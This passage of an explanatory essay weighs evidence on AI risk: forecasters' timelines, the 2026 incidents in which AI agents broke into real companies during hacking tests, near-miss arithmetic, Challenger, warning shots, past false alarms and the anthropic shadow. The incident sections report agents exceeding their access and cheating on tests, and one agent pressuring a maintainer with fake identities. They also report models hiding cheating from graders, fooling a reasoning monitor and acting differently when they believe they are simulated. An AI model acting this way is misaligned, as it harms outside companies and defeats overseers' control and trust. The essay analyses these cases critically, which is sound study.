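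New evidence has moved these forecasts in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. An important reason was that the forecasters had come to expect AI to help less with AI research before then. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Then METR published its study of Anthropic, which contradicted the assumption that had moved their dates back. Lifland and colleagues infer from the study that AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent.

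When a model gives an observation less than a 4 percent chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some internal disagreements about the findings. Lifland and colleagues' other methods also give a range of dates for the superhuman researcher, from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, depending on which trend they extend.

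Other forecasters have named dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Christiano gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin 2026) reports his estimate for an actual takeover. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris puts the chance that misalignment will kill or enslave people, or otherwise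 end normal life, within a year at "maybe 20%", as quoted in Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026).

The table's last column shows how strongly it would count against each forecaster if the event did not happen in time, compared with a sceptic who thought it impossible.

| Forecaster | Event and date | Probability | Likelihood ratio if it does not happen |
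|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, before 2029 | Over 50% | Below 0.5 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% | 0.8 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to automate all white-collar work, before 2028 | 35–65% | 0.35–0.65 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, by November 2027 | 1 in 3 | 0.67 |
| Shlegeris | Misalignment ends normal life, by November 2027 | Maybe 20% | 0.8 |
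| Christiano | AI takeover, in 2027 | About 10% | 0.9 |

A forecast can be hard to refute even if it gives a date. If 2027 passes without a takeover, Christiano's 10 percent forecast will lose very little credibility, and it would take about seven such years in a row, each with the same forecast, to bring the ratio below a half. The forecasts of AI's abilities would lose much more credibility if they failed. They would also be easier to check if they were about public events, since a company might have a superhuman AI researcher for months without telling anyone. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, makes two predictions for 2027 that anyone could check: AI that can beat any game sold on Steam, and AI that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

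OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own use of AI are another way to test forecasts of AI progress. Naam points out that, according to influential forecasts, AI should be able to complete tasks that would take a person years by next year. If the companies' figures are still in minutes or hours at the end of 2027, those forecasts will have failed, whether or not there has been a disaster.

Sceptics can also make their view impossible to refute. In Liron Shapira's *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the commentator Prakash Narayanan expects AI to begin improving itself within a year but puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". When Shapira asks whether an incident far more shocking than the Hugging Face break-in could change his mind, Narayanan replies that he already expects much crazier things and still rules out the death of all humans. Under Bayes' rule, evidence can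 raise a probability of one in a million but not a probability of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

The condition about a slowdown could also protect the forecasts from refutation. The condition is fair, because the forecasts only cover what will happen if nobody slows down. But many people are now asking AI companies to slow down, and some may do so a little. If no superhuman researcher has appeared by the end of 2027, the forecasters could say that the slowdown was substantial and the sceptics could say that it was trivial. The result could count against either side only if they had agreed beforehand on a definition of a slowdown, such as a certain number of months without training a larger model.

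## Near misses: evidence of danger or of safety?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that AI systems had broken into real companies without anyone asking them to. None of these break-ins became a major disaster. A near miss is an event in which some protections failed and the remaining ones, or luck, prevented a disaster. The break-ins fit this description at least loosely, and people have cited them as signs both that danger is close and that the fears are exaggerated.

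### The break-ins of 2026

All the break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability. Developers switch off some safeguards in these tests to find out the most a model can do, and they try to keep the model away from real systems.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a test. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, an unreleased research model, did most of it. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, with the help of its own AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal data and credentials, but no tampering with its public models and datasets. At that point, Hugging Face did not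 yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after a separate alert about its own network, and told the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. Since May, agents had been leaving one another messages on an internal server. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test but let the test continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of the server, so they shut it down and blocked the flaws they knew about. Hacking tests resumed two days later, and on 8 July agents got onto the internet through another flaw. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It calls the behaviour misaligned, but blames an unusual combination of circumstances, including tasks that may have been impossible. No model had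 solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed in their messages.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found on 24 July. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error in tests built by an outside company, Irregular, gave them access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in the hour or so before the package registry removed it. A research model broke into a third company and stopped when it recognised that the target was real. The two companies that Anthropic had reached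 had not noticed anything.

Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September, it withdrew that diagnosis and disclosed a fourth case, from January. It now attributes the cases to two faults in the models: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no sign that the models had aims beyond those tasks or had tried to hide what they did.

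Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta's case came from the same configuration error. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* attributes three break-ins by Google's Gemini in May to that error too. Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked in September. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google's reasons were that the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it recognised a real company's systems. A Google vice-president said that it had "acted appropriately". Critics answered that breaking into the companies was already a serious failure of containment.

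| Developer | Who noticed first | Delay before the developer knew | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | About a week | Private code and data copied |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, in a later review | Up to seven months | Data copied, records deleted, malicious package on 15 systems |
| Meta | Irregular | Not public | Reported changes inside one company's systems |
| Google | Irregular | About two months | None, according to Google |

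### Failed protections or limited harm

In *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, see the Hugging Face case as a sign of worse to come. They argue that AI systems can now take harmful actions their operators did not intend, and that the same failures will do more damage as the systems improve. They also suspect that many incidents stay secret. They cite Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, who points out that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than incidents inside their own networks.

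The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another think tank, rates loss of control on a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control). IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts the incidents known by early August at level 2, partly because the behaviour had spread from test systems to real ones. IST is most worried by a case from testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. IST adds that Hugging Face, an AI company that uses AI to defend itself, was unusually well placed to notice an intruder, so a similar attack elsewhere could have done more harm.

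The best-argued sceptical account is *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, by the law professor Kate Klonick (2026). Klonick argues that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards and built a poor container, then described the result as proof of how powerful its models were. In her view, OpenAI's apology also served to advertise its models. She thinks the problem was a careless company and writes that "Congress should regulate the door", but politicians who took the apology at face value proposed a "kill switch" for rogue machines.

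Later disclosures partly support this. OpenAI handled the June and July alerts carelessly, and Anthropic, Meta and Google really had left their agents a way out. OpenAI's agents, however, got out through a previously unknown flaw. Carelessness is also a poor reason to expect fewer disasters. If a disaster requires a careless company, its probability depends on how often companies are careless, and four leading developers had security failures in their tests within a year. Klonick calls for mandatory incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to outsiders, and does not claim that the danger is small.

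Cal Newport, a computer scientist, goes further, arguing that most people have little to worry about. OpenAI built a system to get round restrictions and hack into servers, so Newport finds it unsurprising that it did so, and blames OpenAI's sloppiness in letting such an unpredictable system act without supervision. After Anthropic and Meta's disclosures, Newport acknowledged in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that the first case had not been a one-off. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur quoted by Scientific American, agrees that such tests have been normal for years, but thinks the models are now capable enough for a failed test to spill into real systems. If so, the same sloppiness is more dangerous than it used to be.

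Another reason for calm is that defenders can detect such attacks. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, points out that the agents left more than 17,000 recorded events, and that the attack probably cost far more than most criminals would pay. Hugging Face did detect the agents, but two of the companies that Claude entered noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

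How much the break-ins should change someone's view also depends on what they expected. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that hacking tests had already shown that frontier models could carry out an attack like this. The new information was that they would do so unasked, to cheat on a test.

Maria, in the earlier example, gave a 26 percent chance that dangerous AI was near after considering the clean record. Suppose she thinks that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, ending without disaster, was 54 percent likely in 2026 if dangerous AI is near and 20 percent likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 2.7, so her probability rises to 49 percent. If she had read the test results and put those likelihoods at 55 and 50 percent instead, it would rise only to 28 percent. These estimates already include the harmless ending, so she should not lower her probability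 again because nobody was badly hurt.

### Near-miss arithmetic

Both sides are describing part of one calculation:

disaster rate = rate of near misses × chance that the remaining protections fail

People who stress the failed protections are talking about how often near misses happen, while people who stress the lack of harm are talking about the chance that a near miss becomes a disaster. Suppose there are five near misses in a year and no disaster. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next near miss becomes a disaster at (0 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 1 in 7. At five near misses a year, the expected number of disasters is about 0.7 a year.

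This figure is alarming but not robust, partly because there is no agreed count of near misses. Counting by cause gives two, the escape at OpenAI and the configuration error at Irregular. Counting the cases the four developers described gives nine. METR has documented 44 incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but some of these involved agents that merely faked their results.

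If all the near misses happened in one year, Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 0.5 disasters a year for two near misses, 0.8 for nine and 0.96 for 44. The formula is n / (n + 2), where n is the number of near misses, so adding trivial incidents pushes the estimate towards one disaster a year. This happens because the rule starts by assuming that a near miss has a 50 percent chance of becoming a disaster, which is absurdly high for an incident such as an agent faking a spreadsheet.

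Other starting beliefs give very different answers from the same five near misses:

| Starting belief about the remaining protections | Chance of failure after five near misses | Disasters per year |
|---|---|---|
| Any chance of failure is equally likely (Laplace) | 1 in 7 | 0.7 |
| They fail 1 time in 10, a belief worth ten past cases | 1 in 15 | 0.3 |
| They fail 1 time in 100, a belief worth a hundred past cases | 1 in 105 | 0.05 |

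Five escapes are good evidence that the remaining protections aren't very weak. If they failed half the time, the chance of five escapes would be only 1 in 32. But five escapes can't show whether the protections fail one time in ten or one time in a thousand, and that difference matters far more for how many disasters to expect.

The severity of each near miss also matters. Suppose each protection fails one time in ten, independently of the others. An event that leaves three protections in place has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster, while an event that leaves only one has a 1 in 10 chance. If four of the year's five near misses left three protections and the fifth left one, the expected number of disasters is about 0.1, and the fifth event accounts for 96 percent of it. Investigators would learn more from studying that event than from counting the other four.

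But protections are seldom independent. If one flaw defeats all three 2 percent of the time, the chance that all three fail is about 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 1,000. Anthropic found an example when it tested whether its monitors would have caught its own cases. One kind of monitor reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated.

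Unlike other accident investigators, AI developers can replay an incident many times, restarting the model from any point in the record to see what it does next. Anthropic did this with the research model that had stopped its attack after recognising a real target. In most of the reruns, the model continued the attack, so its restraint, which had been the last protection, would usually have failed. With Mythos 5, edits that made it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

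Other checks are more reassuring. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three main cases. OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software of its public products can reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the test more than a hundredfold. These results suggest that the near misses overstate the danger from ordinary use. They are weaker evidence about the danger from testing, since developers will keep switching off safeguards to measure what new models can do.

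The break-ins also probably did not come close to a *major* disaster. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a better test score. If nobody had caught them, they would probably have kept trying, at a cost far below a billion dollars. The case is more worrying as evidence about misuse, because an attacker with the same access might have tampered with files that thousands of other companies download.

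### Why people find escapes reassuring

Psychologists and management researchers have found that people tend to treat near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made questionable decisions under pressure. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third only luck saved it. The manager's decisions were the same in all three, but participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one and much more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

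In a second experiment, participants controlling a simulated Mars rover learned that there was a 95 percent chance of a severe storm, and that driving through one carried a 40 percent risk of destroying the wheels. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About 75 percent of this group chose to drive on, compared with 13 percent of the others. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen report in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011) that both groups knew the risk was 40 percent, but the people who had learned of the rover's good record were more comfortable with it.

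Only participants who doubted the official figure could reasonably have lowered their estimate of the risk. Suppose one of them had thought the true risk per storm was equally likely to be 40 percent or 10 percent, and the rover had survived three storms. Survival would be 22 percent likely at the higher risk and 73 percent likely at the lower one, so the expected risk in the next storm would fall from 25 to 17 percent. Participants who accepted the official figure and drove on anyway had become more tolerant of the risk because of good luck, without learning anything about the risk itself.

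Later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin show that the effect depends on how people hear about the near miss. People who learn only that a past hurricane did no damage tend to take fewer precautions, while those who learn how close it came to doing damage do not become complacent and may take more. Google gave the first kind of account when it said that its model did no harm and stopped. Anthropic gave the second kind when it reported that its research model would usually have carried on, a finding that took weeks of extra work after the first reassuring report.

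OpenAI's response to the June alert also fits the pattern. Staff saw agents using an internal server in ways nobody had intended, saw no damage, and let the test continue. That decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight, because companies get many alerts and most turn out not to be serious.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The shuttle programme had completed 24 flights without losing anyone, but on several of them hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The seals had held each time, and managers came to regard the damage as acceptable.

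The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers estimated around 1 in 100, while managers' estimates went as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

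The clean record could not settle this disagreement. A run of 24 safe flights had a 79 percent chance of happening if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were right, so the likelihood ratio was only 0.79. The engineers' estimate was much closer, since NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The near misses provided far better evidence. Some people at NASA reasoned that because gas had burned only a third of the way through a seal, there was a safety factor of three. Feynman rejected this because the designers had not meant the seals to burn at all. The damage showed that something was happening that nobody understood, and nobody could say why the burning had stopped at a third.

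Damage was also more common in the cold. Engineers had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 flights. All four launches with joint temperatures below 18°C had damaged seals, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. The night before the launch, when the forecast was about −1°C, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued for a delay. But the discussion focused on the flights with damage, some of which had been warm. It left out the undamaged flights, nearly all of them warm, which would have made the effect of cold clear. Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later used the full record to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic seal failure that morning was at least 13 percent.

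The many AI tests in which nothing went wrong are the equivalent of the undamaged flights. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs, and its second covered about 481 million records of many kinds. Dividing four cases by either number would be as uninformative as counting harmless conversations. It is more useful to compare the runs that went wrong with similar runs that did not. For example, OpenAI found that agents misbehaved mostly on tasks no model had ever solved. Like the cold, that condition makes the next failure more likely.

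The comparison with the shuttle has limits. Every flight strained the same kind of joint, and a complete failure of that joint was bound to be catastrophic. If containment failed completely in an AI test, a victim might need only a few weeks to repair the damage.

### Whether warning shots come first

A warning shot is an AI-caused event, short of catastrophe, that makes people take larger AI risks more seriously. The Hugging Face break-in was a warning shot for at least some people. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the US Congress presented a bill requiring AI companies to report incidents and to be able to shut their systems down. By September, Anthropic's chief executive was calling for an industry-wide slowdown, though President Trump and the heads of Nvidia and Meta opposed new regulation.

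If catastrophes nearly always follow warning shots, a period without any is good evidence that catastrophe is not close. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers it likely that weaker misaligned systems will give some warnings, and counts this as a reason for hope. But there are reasons to expect fewer warnings as systems grow more capable. A system capable of a treacherous turn would wait until it was likely to succeed, and would be better at concealing a failed attempt. Correcting visible misbehaviour may hide a problem instead of fixing it. Also, if abilities rise quickly, even a clear warning may leave little time to act.

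A short calculation shows how much the first two reasons matter. Let p be the chance that an attempt to cause a catastrophe succeeds, and v the chance that people notice an attempt that fails. If these stay the same from one attempt to the next, and attempts continue until one succeeds, then:

chance of a warning before the first catastrophe = (1 − p)v / (p + (1 − p)v)

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | If people notice every failure | If people notice one failure in five |
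|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 2% |

Attackers that often fail therefore give plenty of warning, even if people miss most of the failures, but a system that waits until it is 90 percent sure of success will probably give none.

One reason to expect warnings is that the first attempts to cause serious harm will probably be clumsy, as the first attempts at deception were. The models in the OpenAI case sometimes tried to tamper with their own records to hide cheating from automated graders, but described these attempts openly in their written reasoning. A misaligned model may also be unable to wait for a better opportunity, since its developer might replace it within months. Human attackers vary even more in skill and patience, so there should be many failed attempts at misuse for every one that succeeds.

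The order of events in 2026 supports this side, because the break-ins came before any event generally agreed to be a major disaster, and people noticed them, though late. But the systems involved were pursuing a test score and had no reason to wait for a better moment. The break-ins are therefore good evidence that careless misalignment gives warnings, but weak evidence that strategic misalignment would.

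To see whether newer models behave better, Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation. They were right, so the lower figure may not reflect how they would behave on a real network.

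## Past warnings that failed, and the bias of survivors

Anyone who calls the break-ins of 2026 a warning is likely to hear that people have raised alarms about new technology for centuries and have usually been wrong. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument at the Munk Debate on AI risk in June 2023. Socrates thought writing would weaken people's memories, the Catholic Church feared printing would end its control of doctrine, and some people believed nobody could breathe on a train going 50 kilometres an hour.

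If people usually overestimate the dangers of new technology, they are probably overestimating the dangers of AI. This inference works only if the past warnings are a fair sample and AI is a typical case. LeCun's examples are all technologies that we still use because they turned out well. People who thought hydrogen airships should not carry passengers were right, so airships don't appear on lists like this one. Not all of the warnings LeCun cites were false alarms, either. The Church did lose control of doctrine, partly because of printed pamphlets. None of the warnings was about mass death.

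Palladium's April 2026 essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists predictions that are closer to the AI case. At various times, many people have expected nuclear war, pollution, resource exhaustion, overpopulation or global warming to destroy civilisation, but civilisation has survived. According to the essay, each prediction needs judging on its own merits, but such fears spread in a similar way.

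The history of apocalyptic fears about technology does not fit the idea that people panic whenever something new appears. During the Industrial Revolution, the public did not fear a technological apocalypse. Even the worry that Britain would run out of coal and lose its industry hardly spread beyond intellectuals. The first such fear to become popular came right after the First World War, when people had just seen what industrial weapons could do. Writers then warned that another war, with even worse weapons, might destroy civilisation.

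The next war killed tens of millions of people and ended with two nuclear bombs. The warning was wrong if it meant that civilisation would end, but right if it meant that technology would soon make a much larger disaster possible. People who compile lists of failed apocalypses judge warnings by whether civilisation ended. Whether a much larger disaster became possible is closer to the question of whether dangerous AI is near, because a major disaster can fall far short of ending civilisation.

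A warning can also be reasonable even if it doesn't come true. If four independent dangers each had a 10 percent chance of destroying civilisation, the chance of surviving all four would still be about 66 percent.

### What a list of false alarms could prove

In an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to find a valid argument in such lists. He was responding to a claim that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. He notes that even the coffee example is doubtful, because kings and queens feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did organise revolutions in them.

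The example may be meant to prove that alarms can be wrong. This refutes anyone who is completely certain that AI will be a disaster, but few people are. Someone who doubts that they will win the lottery should not change their mind on hearing that somebody once won it. Alexander finds the same weakness in an argument from his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. The story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it does not show that superintelligence is possible.

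The coffee example might instead stand for many false alarms, such as the panics over marijuana and violent video games. It would then be an argument from a base rate, the share of past warnings that were false. But one can just as easily list dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and the tensions in Europe before 1914. To use the base rate, a sceptic would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander suspects that nobody has done this, and that it may be impossible.

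People may have a natural bias towards worrying too much, but they may also have one towards ignoring problems that are frightening to think about or expensive to fix. To find out which bias is stronger, we would again have to count how often people had worried too much and how often too little.

The last possibility is that each false alarm is a small piece of evidence that adds to the others. Its weight depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose we are unsure whether 50 or only 10 of 100 famous warnings were false alarms. Someone who searches the whole list for a false alarm will find one in either case, so the example has a likelihood ratio of 1. If someone instead picks a warning at random and it was a false alarm, the ratio is 5 in favour of the higher number. Alexander thinks that even a random pick would matter little, because we have so much more direct evidence about whether any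 particular thing is dangerous.

The closest thing to a systematic count covers health and the environment. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which regulators had supposedly acted against a trivial or imaginary risk. According to Dialogue Earth, only four were actually false alarms. About a third showed evidence of a real risk, and in another third scientists still could not tell.

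We can't infer from the study by Hansen and colleagues that only four warnings in 88 are false, because they collected only cases that somebody had already called false alarms and where regulators were involved. They would have missed any warning too implausible for a government to act on. They did show that many famous "false alarms" were not false. A collection of case studies from the European Environment Agency has the opposite problem. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that most of the agency's cases are early warnings that nobody acted on. Counting those would make almost every warning look justified.

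Even a good base rate would need adjusting for who is giving the warning. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly disagreed with him. AI experts are divided, and some of the most prominent are worried. A sceptic would therefore need a sample of warnings on which experts in the relevant field disagreed, which would be much smaller than the usual list of panics.

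### Warnings about AI itself

Failed warnings about AI are more relevant than failed warnings about trains, because they may share assumptions with current warnings. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose has said that AI safety advocates have a "crying wolf problem", since companies keep releasing systems and the world hasn't ended. To judge this claim, we need to know what people predicted and when they expected it to happen.

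The best-known example is GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that the model could write several paragraphs of plausible prose, but withheld the largest version in case people used it for fake news, impersonation, spam or phishing. Many journalists reported that OpenAI considered it too dangerous to release. OpenAI called the delay an experiment and was unsure that it was the right decision. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

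Anyone has been able to download GPT-2 since then and run it without safeguards, so protections can't explain why it did so little harm. Its record is good evidence against the hypothesis that the ability to write fluent text is enough for a program to do great damage to public debate. OpenAI did not forecast a catastrophe, so the record does not count against any forecast of one. Criminals now use AI for scams and fraud, so OpenAI may have been right about the kind of harm but wrong about which model would cause it.

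Warnings about deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings) were clearer about timing. In January 2024, at the start of a year in which dozens of countries held elections, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum gave AI as a major reason. That month, a political consultant used an imitation of President Biden's voice in automated calls urging people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary election.

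The flood of AI misinformation that many people expected did not follow. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that its fact-checkers identified around the year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan looked at 78 uses of AI in elections and found that half were not meant to deceive. They thought most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. Meta has an interest in playing down the problem, and a count of fakes does not measure how many votes they changed, but the flood people predicted would have been conspicuous.

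This weakens the hypothesis that a shortage of convincing fakes had been holding back political deception. People who want to mislead voters can crop a photograph or simply lie. The failure is limited evidence about chatbots that argue with voters one at a time, and even less about weapons or hacking. It does suggest asking, for each new warning, whether AI would supply something attackers lack. Skilled hackers are scarce, so a model that can replace them could make a large difference. Good laboratory advice helps someone trying to make a virus, but they also need materials and practical skill.

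Sceptics also point out that models have crossed regulatory thresholds for training without causing a disaster. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, for example, required developers to tell the government about models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Krishnan treats the absence of disaster as a failed prediction, but requiring developers to report a model does not imply that it will cause a disaster. If officials thought that each model above the threshold had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, ten harmless models would be only weak evidence against their view, though they would be strong evidence against the view that every such model was likely to be catastrophic.

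Some proposals came closer to making that claim about models trained with much less computation. In a 2023 report, The Future Society, a non-profit, said that models trained with 10^23 to 10^26 operations might pose an existential risk if they were seriously misaligned. It wanted developers to pause work on any model they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released Llama 2, a model above the lower limit, for anyone to download. Llama 2 has been freely available for more than three years without causing a catastrophe, which is strong evidence that 10^23 operations were not enough to make a model catastrophic with the methods of the time. It is weak evidence about models trained with a thousand times as much computation, or about future models that use the same amount more efficiently.

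Several of the most famous warnings gave no date, so the people who made them can't claim credit for never having been wrong. The March 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause but did not predict a catastrophe within six months. The one-sentence statement that May, which compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, gave no date either. Hinton did give a range in 2023, saying that AI smarter than people might arrive in five to 20 years. That range runs from 2028 to 2043, so nobody can fairly call it a false alarm yet.

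Some specific forecasts about AI have failed, including the one Sacks criticised, that a single model would race ahead of its rivals. However, Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated the speed of progress. A fair sample would also include warnings that came true. By 2016, safety researchers were warning that AI systems would exploit loopholes in how people scored them, and OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust particular assumptions, such as that fluent text is dangerous in itself, but they do not show that people who worry about AI are generally wrong.

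### The anthropic shadow

Anyone who looks back at a past warning of human extinction will find that it failed, because nobody would be alive to look back if it had come true. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes leave observers. If this effect makes our survival worthless as evidence, a sceptic can't use the long history of failed extinction warnings, or the fact that AI has not killed everyone so far, to argue against near-term dangerous AI.

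Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), after some people had feared that an American particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. They argued that the long history of life does not show that cosmic catastrophes are rare, because any observers would find that their own planet had survived, however often such catastrophes happened. They used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If catastrophes often sterilised whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that a habitable planet is sterilised at most about once in a billion years.

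In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), the astronomer Milan Ćirković quantifies this effect with a hypothetical example. A huge volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in some past period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it if it happens. Out of 1,000 planets like this, 500 have no eruption, and everyone lives. The other 500 have an eruption, and observers survive on only 50 of them. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, 50 have an eruption in their past, which is about 9 percent. Observers who took 9 percent as the probability of an eruption would underestimate the true 50 percent by a factor of 5.5.

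If P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance that observers survive it, the share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This share approaches zero as Q does, whatever P is. Ćirković concludes that the past is useless as a guide to events nobody could survive. In a 2010 paper, he and two colleagues, including Bostrom, coined the term "anthropic shadow" for the set of histories that nobody can observe.

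### Survival as evidence

The arithmetic is correct but incomplete. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survival is itself evidence of a low risk, and that this exactly cancels the bias. For example, suppose we do not know whether our planet is one of 500 high-risk planets, where the chance of an eruption is 50 percent, or one of 500 low-risk planets, where it is 10 percent. As before, life survives one eruption in ten.

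| What happens | High-risk planets | Low-risk planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 250 | 450 |
| Eruption, and life survives | 25 | 5 |
| Eruption, and life ends | 225 | 45 |

Jack lives on one of these planets and finds traces of an eruption in its past. His reasoning can go in three steps:

1. Life survives on 275 high-risk planets and 455 low-risk ones. His being alive therefore favours low risk, with a likelihood ratio of 0.60 for high risk against low.
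2. Among the surviving planets, an eruption appears in the past of 25 out of 275 high-risk ones and 5 out of 455 low-risk ones. Given that he is alive, finding an eruption favours high risk by about 8.3 to one.
3. Multiplying the two ratios gives 5 to one in favour of high risk.

An astronomer who could watch all 1,000 planets from a safe distance would see eruptions on 250 high-risk planets and 50 low-risk ones, a ratio of 5 to 1. Jack reaches the same ratio even though he could never have observed a fatal eruption on his own planet. If he had found no eruption, he and the astronomer would both have put the ratio at 250 to 450.

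Ćirković's factor of 5.5 comes from considering only what happens once survival is assumed. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how likely something was before the latest evidence. A doctor makes the same mistake by relying on a positive test without considering how rare the disease is.

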